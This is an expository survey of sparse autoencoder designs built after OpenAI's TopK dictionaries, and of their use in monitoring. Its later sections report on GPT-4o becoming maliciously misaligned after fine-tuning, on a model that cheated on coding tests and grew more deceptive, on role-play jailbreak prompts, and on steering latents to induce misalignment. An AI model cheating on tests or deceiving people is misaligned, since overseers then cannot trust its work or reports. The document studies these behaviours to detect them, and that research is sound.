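Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, is one of the two main projects through which the dictionaries spread. It gives each latent its own page and lets visitors enter text to see which latents it activates. Readers can therefore test a latent more strictly than in OpenAI's viewer, by trying similar text that should not activate it. The page for one layer 10 latent has a description by GPT-4o mini, "references to file paths and applications", and draws its examples from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens in total. A latent that activates once in a million tokens would have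 about three examples in that sample.

The other project is SAE Lens, an open-source library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts OpenAI's dictionaries in a format that the library can load with one command, so researchers can compare them with other groups' dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists several of these from 2024, including sets by Joseph Bloom and Apollo Research.

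### A test on countries and continents

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, made such a comparison by testing whether separate groups of latents carry a city's country and its continent. They swapped latent values between cities. If the latents that carry Toronto's country take the values they have for Tokyo, GPT-2 should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

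A training procedure chose which latents to swap, using 40 cities that GPT-2 small knows. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the intended fact and one for keeping the other fact. The table gives the scores for changing the country:

| Units swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates of the residual stream | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's dictionary | 73 | 70 |
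| Bloom's dictionary | 43 | 64 |
| Better of Apollo's two dictionaries | 59 | 44 |
| Directions learned from labelled examples | 94 | 94 |

OpenAI's dictionary performed best of the four, but no better than single coordinates. In layer 1, swapping its latents changed the country 95% of the time but kept the continent only 51% of the time. Swapping the entire activation would do about as well if half the city pairs shared a continent, so a score in the low 70s may reflect very little separation between country and continent.

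Directions learned from labelled examples separated a city's country from its continent almost perfectly, so the model does keep the two facts apart, but the dictionary's latents don't match that division. This result covers one pair of facts in a small model, and Chaudhary and Geiger intervened only at the city's own token. Still, a reader browsing the viewer could easily find a latent that activates on Canadian cities and label it "Canada", without any sign that changing it would also change which continent the model places Toronto in.

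## Later architectures that changed the TopK design

Gao and colleagues ended their paper by listing improvements they hoped for. They thought it was probably a mistake to give every token exactly k latents, they wanted a way to train very large dictionaries with less compute, and they worried that 64 tokens were too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Later designs address all of these limits. Some also address a problem OpenAI didn't list, which is that a larger dictionary can split a concept into pieces or leave gaps in its coverage.

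### One budget for the whole batch

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, so a comma gets as many as the most informative word in a sentence. Gao and colleagues said that ideally they would fix only the average number per token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by pooling the scores from a batch of B tokens and keeping the B × k highest, regardless of which tokens they come from.

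Suppose k = 2 and the batch has two tokens, each with three latents that score above zero:

| | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Token 2 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 |

Both rules keep four latents. If the latents' directions are at right angles, each discarded latent adds the square of its score to the error. TopK's total error is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17, while BatchTopK's is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

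With this rule, whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same sentence could give different results in different batches. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a single threshold for all latents, the average over many batches of the smallest value that BatchTopK kept. With the example's value of 0.4 as the threshold, a new token with scores of 0.8, 0.45 and 0.3 would have two active latents. Gao and colleagues had already tried a fixed threshold on finished TopK autoencoders, but they had trained those only with exactly k latents per token.

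The experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had also used, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK generally had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and degraded their predictions less. It activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that begins each text, which carries little information.

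BatchTopK's gain over TopK may be small, though. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained both designs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and five values of k from 20 to 320. The share of variance explained never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points, although BatchTopK used 3% to 6% fewer active latents because its L0 in the test was slightly below k. On this evidence, OpenAI was right that a fixed k is suboptimal, but fixing k worsens reconstruction only slightly.

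### A threshold for each latent

BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for the whole dictionary. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate one for each latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a way to train them in July 2024, the month after OpenAI's release. Their loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here ‖z‖₀ is the number of latents that are active on the token. On a single token, the thresholds have no slope for gradient descent to follow, as with ProLU. But averaged over a huge number of tokens, raising a threshold slightly always switches off a few borderline activations. The average loss therefore does have a slope with respect to the threshold θ:

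slope = (R − λ) × p(θ)

R is the average amount by which those borderline activations reduce the squared error, and p(θ) measures how common they are. Training raises the threshold if R is less than the penalty λ and lowers it if R is greater. For a latent whose direction is at right angles to the others, an activation of size a reduces the squared error by a², so with λ = 0.05 its threshold would settle where θ² = 0.05, at about 0.22.

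In practice, the program estimates this slope from the tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few tokens fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. The penalty affects only the thresholds, and the rest of the autoencoder trains purely for reconstruction, as it does under TopK.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU autoencoders with TopK and Gated ones on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, and the TopK runs included OpenAI's auxiliary loss. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructions preserved the model's predictions consistently better than Gated ones and at least as well as TopK ones, often slightly better. JumpReLU also avoids the partial sort that TopK needs to find the largest scores, and it had few dead latents without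 an auxiliary loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call it "a mild improvement" over earlier methods, which seems about right for results from one model.

Comparisons between BatchTopK and JumpReLU gave mixed results. On GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and damaged the model's predictions less at every sparsity they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower reconstruction error, but it damaged predictions less only at k = 16, not at 32 or 64. They trained their JumpReLU autoencoders on only 1 billion tokens, an eighth of what Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used, so more training might have improved JumpReLU's results.

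BatchTopK's clearer advantage is that researchers can set the average number of active latents directly instead of searching for the right λ. JumpReLU can come close to this, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained a version whose penalty, λ(L0/target − 1)², is zero when the number of active latents matches a chosen target.

### Anthropic's version of JumpReLU

In January 2025 Anthropic published its own training recipe for JumpReLU. The recipe replaces the count of active latents with a tanh penalty, like the one in Anthropic's August 2024 test. For a latent with a decoder direction of length one and value z, the penalty is proportional to tanh(4z), which is 0.38 at z = 0.1 and 0.999 at z = 1.

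The recipe also lets the artificial gradient around the threshold reach every weight in the autoencoder. The penalty starts at zero and grows throughout training. To prevent dead latents, Anthropic adds a very small loss for each latent below its threshold, which pushes inactive latents back up. This loss has the same purpose as AuxK but works differently. Anthropic found its version extremely helpful, but hadn't tested all the choices in the recipe separately.

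*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each dictionary on 1 billion tokens. It used more than 100 tasks to measure how well small groups of latents identified labelled concepts. Both designs behaved similarly and did poorly when few latents were active, but JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK when many were active (high L0).

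They suspect the separate thresholds explain this. A single threshold can be too low for one latent, which then activates on irrelevant text, and too high for another, which misses examples of its concept. In tests on artificial data, the JumpReLU autoencoders also tended to stay near the correct number of active latents over a wide range of penalties, whereas BatchTopK uses whatever average the researchers choose.

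### When k is too low

The main claim of *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is that training corrupts the latents if k is below the number of features present. This matters for choosing k in every member of the TopK family. People usually treat k as a trade-off, assuming that fewer latents give a rougher but still valid description.

For example, suppose feature B occurs together with feature A 80% of the time and alone the other 20%. Both have strength 1, their directions are at right angles, and the autoencoder can use only one latent on these tokens. A correct latent for B leaves a squared error of 1 whenever A is also present, or 0.8 on average. A latent that points halfway between A and B reconstructs the pair perfectly and leaves an error of 0.5 when B is alone, or 0.1 on average. Training therefore pushes the latent toward the mixture, even though the mixture represents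 neither feature correctly. If the features tend to avoid each other instead, the latent for B gains a negative component of A.

The researchers confirmed this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only 5 active latents, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. On a plot of error against L0, the standard way to compare designs, the correct dictionary would have ranked below the corrupted one. With 18 active latents, some latents were wrong but many were still correct, whereas with 5 every latent was affected.

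In real models, nobody knows the true number of features active per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly by measuring how strongly the decoder directions of supposedly inactive latents aligned with the activations. A dictionary of clean latents should show little of this overlap. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0, the number of active latents per token, fell below roughly 200. Performance on labelled concepts peaked at about the same L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

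OpenAI's results on GPT-2 small fit this, since latents matched labelled concepts better as k increased up to about 256. OpenAI's usual k of 32 therefore looks low. But Gao and colleagues also found that simple explanations worked worse at higher k, and raising k from 32 to 200 means reading six times as many latents on each token. The overlap test is also a rough guide, because its score stayed nearly flat over a wide range of high L0 in some dictionaries.

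### Predicting k for each token

A single average may be wrong for particular tokens even if it's right overall. Stępień and colleagues' own design, SoftSAE, tackles this by adding a small neural network that reads each activation and predicts how many latents it needs:

k̂ = k_max × σ(MLP(x))

MLP(x) is the small network's output, σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and k_max is twice the target average. A penalty helps keep the average k̂ from rising above that target.

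Picking the top k̂ latents is a discrete step, so gradient descent can't train the predictor through it. During most of training, SoftSAE instead gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂. The highest-scoring latents get weights near 1 and the rest get weights near 0. The autoencoder can still pass information through latents with tiny nonzero weights, so for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps, SoftSAE freezes the predictor and uses an ordinary TopK with the predicted number of latents.

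The predictions make intuitive sense, with more latents going to sentences that require more context or knowledge and to images with text or several objects. But varying the number of latents didn't improve reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B. At a target of 40 latents, SoftSAE explained 84.6% of the variance with about 37 active, while TopK explained 85.7% with 40. Training took about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the other designs. Stępień and colleagues say the soft selection becomes a bottleneck for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, roughly 1/250 the size of OpenAI's. *SoftSAE* makes a stronger case for the quality of its latents, which often did better than TopK's on the absorption test described below.

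*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) presents another adaptive design, which uses sparsemax to choose the number of latents. Sparsemax turns a list of scores into weights that add up to one and sets the weakest to exactly zero.

### Adding a penalty back to TopK

TopK training ignores every score that misses the cut, so those scores can be high for no good reason. OpenAI's remedy was Multi-TopK.

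*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) tries a sparsity penalty, even though avoiding one was a main reason for using TopK. One version applies an L1 penalty only to latents outside the top k, which pushes their scores towards zero without directly shrinking the latents that the decoder uses. The other penalises the ratio of the sum of the absolute scores to the square root of the sum of their squares. Scores of (3, 0, 0) give a ratio of 1, while (1, 1, 1) gives about 1.73, so the penalty favours scores dominated by a few large values. Halving every score leaves the ratio the same, which removes the usual incentive to shrink all the scores.

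In tests on three vision models and two image datasets, both penalties made latents more interpretable without worsening reconstruction. The ratio penalty also made reconstruction less sensitive to changes in k after training. The tests didn't include a language model, so it's unclear whether OpenAI's dictionaries would also benefit.

### Cheaper training for very large dictionaries

Gao and colleagues used fast GPU routines, but their autoencoder still had to score every latent on every token. They suggested a mixture-of-experts design to reduce this computation. Mudide, Engels and colleagues tried that design four months later in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

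A Switch autoencoder contains many small TopK autoencoders, called experts, and a router that uses the activation to assign each expert a probability. Only the most probable expert encodes and decodes the activation. The program multiplies that expert's output by its probability, which gives the router a gradient to learn from. If 64 experts divided 16 million latents equally, the encoder would score only 250,000 latents per token, which would also reduce the memory needed to store the scores.

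Left to itself, the router might send nearly everything to a few experts. Mudide and colleagues therefore add a balancing loss:

L_balance = N × Σ f_i P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of activations sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. If two experts each receive half the activations and have an average probability of 0.5, the loss is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If the router sends every activation to one expert with probability 1, the loss is 2.

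On GPT-2 small, with k = 32, Switch autoencoders often matched the reconstruction error of ordinary TopK autoencoders with about a tenth of the training compute. When both kinds used the same computation per token, Switch autoencoders could have more latents and had lower error at every sparsity tested. At the extreme, dividing 24,576 latents among 128 experts cut the computation per token by a factor of 128, and the Switch autoencoder still performed about as well as a ReLU autoencoder of the same total size.

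However, with the same total number of latents, Switch reconstructed activations worse than TopK. Mudide and colleagues think this is because features don't divide cleanly into separate groups, so several experts have to learn the same ones. Between 5% and 10% of the latents in a Switch dictionary had a near-copy in the same dictionary, whereas TopK dictionaries had almost none. Anyone monitoring one concept would have to find its copies in all of the experts.

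The loss in quality also depends on which activations the autoencoder reconstructs. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 8 experts and the same number of latents, the variance explained fell only from 98.9% to 98.7% for the residual stream, but from 84.6% to 80.3% for attention outputs and from 78.2% to 73.3% for MLP outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder decomposes the residual stream, where the loss was smallest in these tests. But the tests used only small models, and the savings are counts of arithmetic operations rather than measured training times.

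Researchers can also train a dictionary in less memory without changing its architecture, by storing numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. A dictionary of about 1 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, needs about 4.8 billion weights. At the usual 4 bytes each, the weights take up 19 gigabytes, and the two running averages that Adam keeps for every weight bring the total to 58 gigabytes before training begins. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports using quantization to fit a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU. The post tested eleven combinations of precision settings on one layer each of two small models, and Adam's running averages were the main values that had to stay precise.

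### Averaging over a whole turn

Even if OpenAI had trained on passages longer than 64 tokens, long texts would still have been hard to study. With k = 32, a 1,000-token answer has 32,000 latent activations to read, many of which concern only a single word or a piece of grammar.

In June 2026 Anthropic described the turn-averaged autoencoder, a different approach that came from its fellowship programme. It averages the residual stream over one complete user or assistant message and decomposes the resulting vector. Each message then has one fixed set of active latents, regardless of its length. Averaging favours properties of the whole text. In a ten-token message, a feature for "this answer is wrong" with a strength of 0.2 on every token has an average of 0.2, while a feature for a particular word with a strength of 1 on only one token has an average of 0.1.

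In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained a turn-averaged dictionary on a middle layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It used BatchTopK with 32,768 latents and k = 128. In one conversation, the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, instead of 88. The strongest latents in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged dictionary had latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles and for stating wrong facts confidently. The researchers picked this example because the contrast was clear, so it shows what the method can do but not how often it does so.

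Anthropic's broader test used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge. The judge chose turn-averaged latents over ordinary ones as the more complete description of a message 77% of the time. But when it used the latents to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary latents and 74% with turn-averaged ones. Ordinary latents often name specific words in the message, which makes the message easy to identify.

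The method also worked on messages 150 times as long as the average training message. But it can't replace an ordinary dictionary, because the average contains no information about individual tokens. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged dictionary to reconstruct single tokens, its error was 1.8 times the average squared length of the activations, which is worse than always predicting zero.

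Temporal autoencoders keep a separate set of latents for each token but encourage some of them to change slowly. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) does this with a training loss that rewards a chosen group of latents for having similar values on neighbouring tokens. The method was a response to the complaint that dictionaries often find only noisy concepts tied to particular tokens. Der and colleagues object that latents for abstract concepts often activate at scattered points in a text, so smoothness may be the wrong thing to reward.

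### Splitting and the search for basic units

As a dictionary grows, a latent for one concept often splits into several narrower ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw this in 2023 with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, and a larger dictionary had three, including one mainly for the digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text.

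Splitting would be harmless if it eventually stopped at a set of indivisible features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dictionaries are heading towards such a set. A canonical set would be unique, complete and made up of indivisible units.

To test completeness, latents from a larger dictionary were moved into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others overlapped with existing latents and could only replace them. A larger dictionary therefore adds new concepts and also changes the boundaries of old ones.

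"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. Many latents turned out to be combinations, such as one for Einstein that split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Latents in a large dictionary often broke down into ones resembling those of a smaller dictionary, so a bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily have more basic latents.

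This makes it hard to treat OpenAI's 16 million latents as an inventory of GPT-4's concepts, though a different method might still find canonical features. A dictionary of 1 million or 100 million latents would probably have divided the same activations differently, and the training loss gives no basis for choosing the right division.

### Nested dictionaries

Absorption is a more serious fault than splitting for anyone who relies on a single latent, because the latent for a general concept goes silent on some examples without any sign that it has. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known response. They order the latents and require the first few thousand, say, to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary:

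L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the chosen sizes m

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. A small group has too few latents to represent rare details, so it learns general concepts, and the latents added in larger groups learn specific ones.

The earlier example of "starts with S" and "snake" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the two directions have length one and are at right angles, and the activation on "snake" is their sum. An ordinary TopK autoencoder can use one latent instead of two by giving its "snake" latent the combined direction and leaving "starts with S" off. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, "starts with S" might be in the smallest group and "snake" only in the full dictionary. The smallest group must then reconstruct the activation without the "snake" latent. Its squared error is 2 if "starts with S" is off and 1 if it is on, so training keeps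 it on. This protection is lost if both latents are in the smallest group.

The results in *SoftSAE* allow a comparison on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the absorption rate for latents that represent a word's first letter, measured with SAEBench, where lower is better:

| k | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.056 | 0.226 |
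| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.029 |

Matryoshka had by far the lowest absorption up to k = 160, but the highest at k = 320. It also explained 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points less of the variance than TopK throughout, a small loss if the latents are more dependable.

In the table, raising k from 40 to 160 also cut absorption in a plain TopK autoencoder from 0.275 to 0.060, about as low as Matryoshka's at k = 40. Splitting fell too, from an average of three latents for each first letter at k = 20 to one at k = 160. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that many dictionaries have too few active latents. But the dictionaries in the table had only 16,384 latents, and absorption usually gets worse as dictionaries grow, so a higher k might not be enough at 16 million.

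Nesting doesn't produce canonical units either, because researchers choose the group sizes, and different sizes would separate general from specific concepts differently. But the idea is easy to adapt. For example, Der and colleagues built a dictionary in which the first 16,384 latents reconstruct the average of a message and all 32,768 reconstruct its individual tokens. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, compared with 0.097 and 0.162 for dictionaries specialised for each task.

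### What survives of OpenAI's recipe

Several of these designs copy OpenAI's settings so closely that the influence is easy to document:

| Design | Kept from OpenAI | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | AuxK, usually with 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32 | The limit applies to the batch |
| Switch | TopK, aligned encoder and decoder at the start, geometric median, learning rate proportional to 1/√n | Many small encoders, no AuxK |
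| SoftSAE | AuxK with a weight of 1/32, half as many auxiliary latents as the activation has entries, and a limit of 10 million for dead latents | A separate k for each token |

Other researchers use OpenAI's original design almost unchanged. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses the same TopK equations, aligned initialization and geometric median, and cites OpenAI for the claim that TopK is easier to train than ReLU.

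Later designs have been less likely to keep OpenAI's constant learning rate. Switch and SoftSAE both reduce the rate over the last 20% of training, as Anthropic does. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had listed learning-rate schedules among the likely improvements.

Some similarities between later autoencoders and OpenAI's are not evidence of influence. Anthropic's 2025 recipe initializes the encoder as a scaled copy of the decoder's transpose, but Anthropic had published that idea before OpenAI did, and Gao and colleagues describe the two proposals as concurrent. Google developed autoencoders trained with JumpReLU from its earlier work on Gated autoencoders, and used TopK as a comparison. Turn-averaging came from Anthropic's difficulty reading long transcripts, not from OpenAI's remark about 64-token contexts.

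The large public collections also differ in their use of TopK. Llama Scope uses a modified TopK for training and JumpReLU afterwards, while Google's Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU from the start. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (October 2026) still used Llama Scope's dictionaries, at all 32 layers of a Llama model.

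## Use of sparse autoencoders in practical tasks since 2024

When OpenAI announced the GPT-4 sparse autoencoder, it hoped that features would eventually help people monitor and steer models. Gao and colleagues added that much more could be done to learn which metrics predict usefulness. OpenAI has since used smaller sparse autoencoders to find directions that control bad behaviour in GPT-4o, a later model. Other researchers have compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, and the simpler methods have usually performed better.

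### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o further on a small dataset of insecure code (fine-tuning) made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect, and they used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause.

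They did not use the 16-million-latent dictionary, which belongs to a different model. The new one had the same TopK design and the usual AuxK settings, but differed in other ways:

| | GPT-4 dictionary, 2024 | GPT-4o dictionary, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16 million | 2.1 million |
| Active per token (k) | Not published | 64 |
| Layer | Five-sixths of the way through | Middle |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 136 billion |
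| Context length | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

On average, each latent in the newer dictionary was active on about 4 million training tokens. That is at least three times the average for the GPT-4 dictionary, if the GPT-4 dictionary used a k of 512 or less. The longer contexts may also have mattered, because many of the important latents respond to the tone of a long passage rather than to particular words.

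To find those latents, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and record each latent's average activation.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activation increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the model with each of these, by adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation of every token, and have another model grade the answers.
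4. Read the texts that activate the latents with the strongest effects.

The ten strongest latents included several for sarcasm and one that the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this latent made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

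The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because that lowers the training loss, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

The toxic persona latent also looks promising for monitoring. Its change in activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but some of those models had also been used to rank the latents, so this wasn't an independent test. In experiments that mixed good and bad training data, the latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the usual evaluation detected misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

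A rise at 5% could be an early warning or a false alarm, since the model had not yet misbehaved in the evaluation. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests, so this result favours the early-warning interpretation.

Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler ways of finding directions. They also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, a model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But they would have had to recognise these latents as a problem from their descriptions, because the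 steering test requires a known behaviour to grade.

Similar latents exist in other models. A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme found some independently in May 2025, according to *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four open models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

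### Looking for causes instead of changes

The latents that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that cause the bad behaviour, and the comparison requires a version of the model from before the problem appeared. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated each latent's effect on particular answers from a single model. They asked how much less likely an answer would become if the activation extended only an average distance along the latent's direction:

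δ_i = −(g · d_i)((a − ā) · d_i)

Here d_i is the latent's decoder direction, a is the activation on one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's prediction loss with respect to the activation. Suppose the activation extends 3 units further than average along d_i, and each unit lowers the loss on a bad answer by 0.2. Then δ_i is 0.6. If each unit lowers the loss on a good answer to the same prompt by 0.05, δ_i for that answer is 0.15. The difference, 0.45, measures how much more the latent promotes the bad answer than the good one.

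This method is close to the one used to find the profanity latent in GPT-2 small, but it does not use the encoder or TopK. It uses the dictionary only as a list of candidate directions, so a latent can score well even if TopK would have set it to zero.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad answers, and on a model that sometimes wrongly validated a user's beliefs, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the method's top 100 latents included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 ranked by change in activation. The same latent ranked first both times. It activates on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

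A second post from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the GPT-4o dictionary again to examine latents that had become less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The latent whose activity fell most is especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the latents that best reduced misalignment had little effect on the original model's alignment when the researchers suppressed them, so it seems that they can protect against misalignment even though suppressing them is not enough to cause it.

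None of these three studies appears to use the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say they typically use a dictionary with 2 million latents. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer sparse autoencoder study in 2026.

### Comparison with ordinary classifiers

If a sparse autoencoder separates a model's concepts cleanly, it should be easier to train a classifier on its latents than on the model's raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, almost twice as many as in OpenAI's probe test. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players' names to deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.

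They used Google's public sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, with up to about 1 million latents, and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five methods applied to the raw activation of the last token: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random yes example above a random no example, which is 0.5 for guessing.

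Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They did this first without the autoencoder classifiers and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without the autoencoder classifiers.

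They had expected the latents to help more when data was poor, so they also trained classifiers on as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, the autoencoder classifiers had no meaningful advantage under any of these conditions. They often did worse than logistic regression on text that differed from the training data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

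The results also depend heavily on the baseline. An earlier study by Anthropic had found a small advantage for latents when a classifier used each latent's highest value over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which the autoencoder classifier won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a raw-activation classifier that learned which tokens to focus on.

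Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about other positive results, some of which also rely on last-token baselines. OpenAI's own evidence is more favourable. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders beat those built on raw activations when little computation was available at monitoring time. When more was available, asking the model whether a text had the property being monitored was a reasonable alternative.

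Kantamneni and colleagues also used the 113 datasets to compare eight autoencoder designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, which is relevant to OpenAI's question about metrics. Newer designs, which generally reconstruct activations better, were slightly better as classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

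### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a single safety problem, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Both sets included harmful requests disguised with tricks, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for the number of words in a dangerous instruction. The test set used different tricks. The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few latents to generalize better, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

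A linear classifier on the raw activations generalized better than classifiers on sparse autoencoder latents. It had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single latent couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

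Some of the relevant information seems to be missing from the dictionary. When Smith and colleagues trained the linear classifier on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. After the chat fine-tuning, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

The dictionaries did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. While inspecting the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team noticed one for question marks. All the questions in the data were harmless, so a classifier could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign of a harmless prompt. The team fixed this before the comparison, which also helped the linear classifier.

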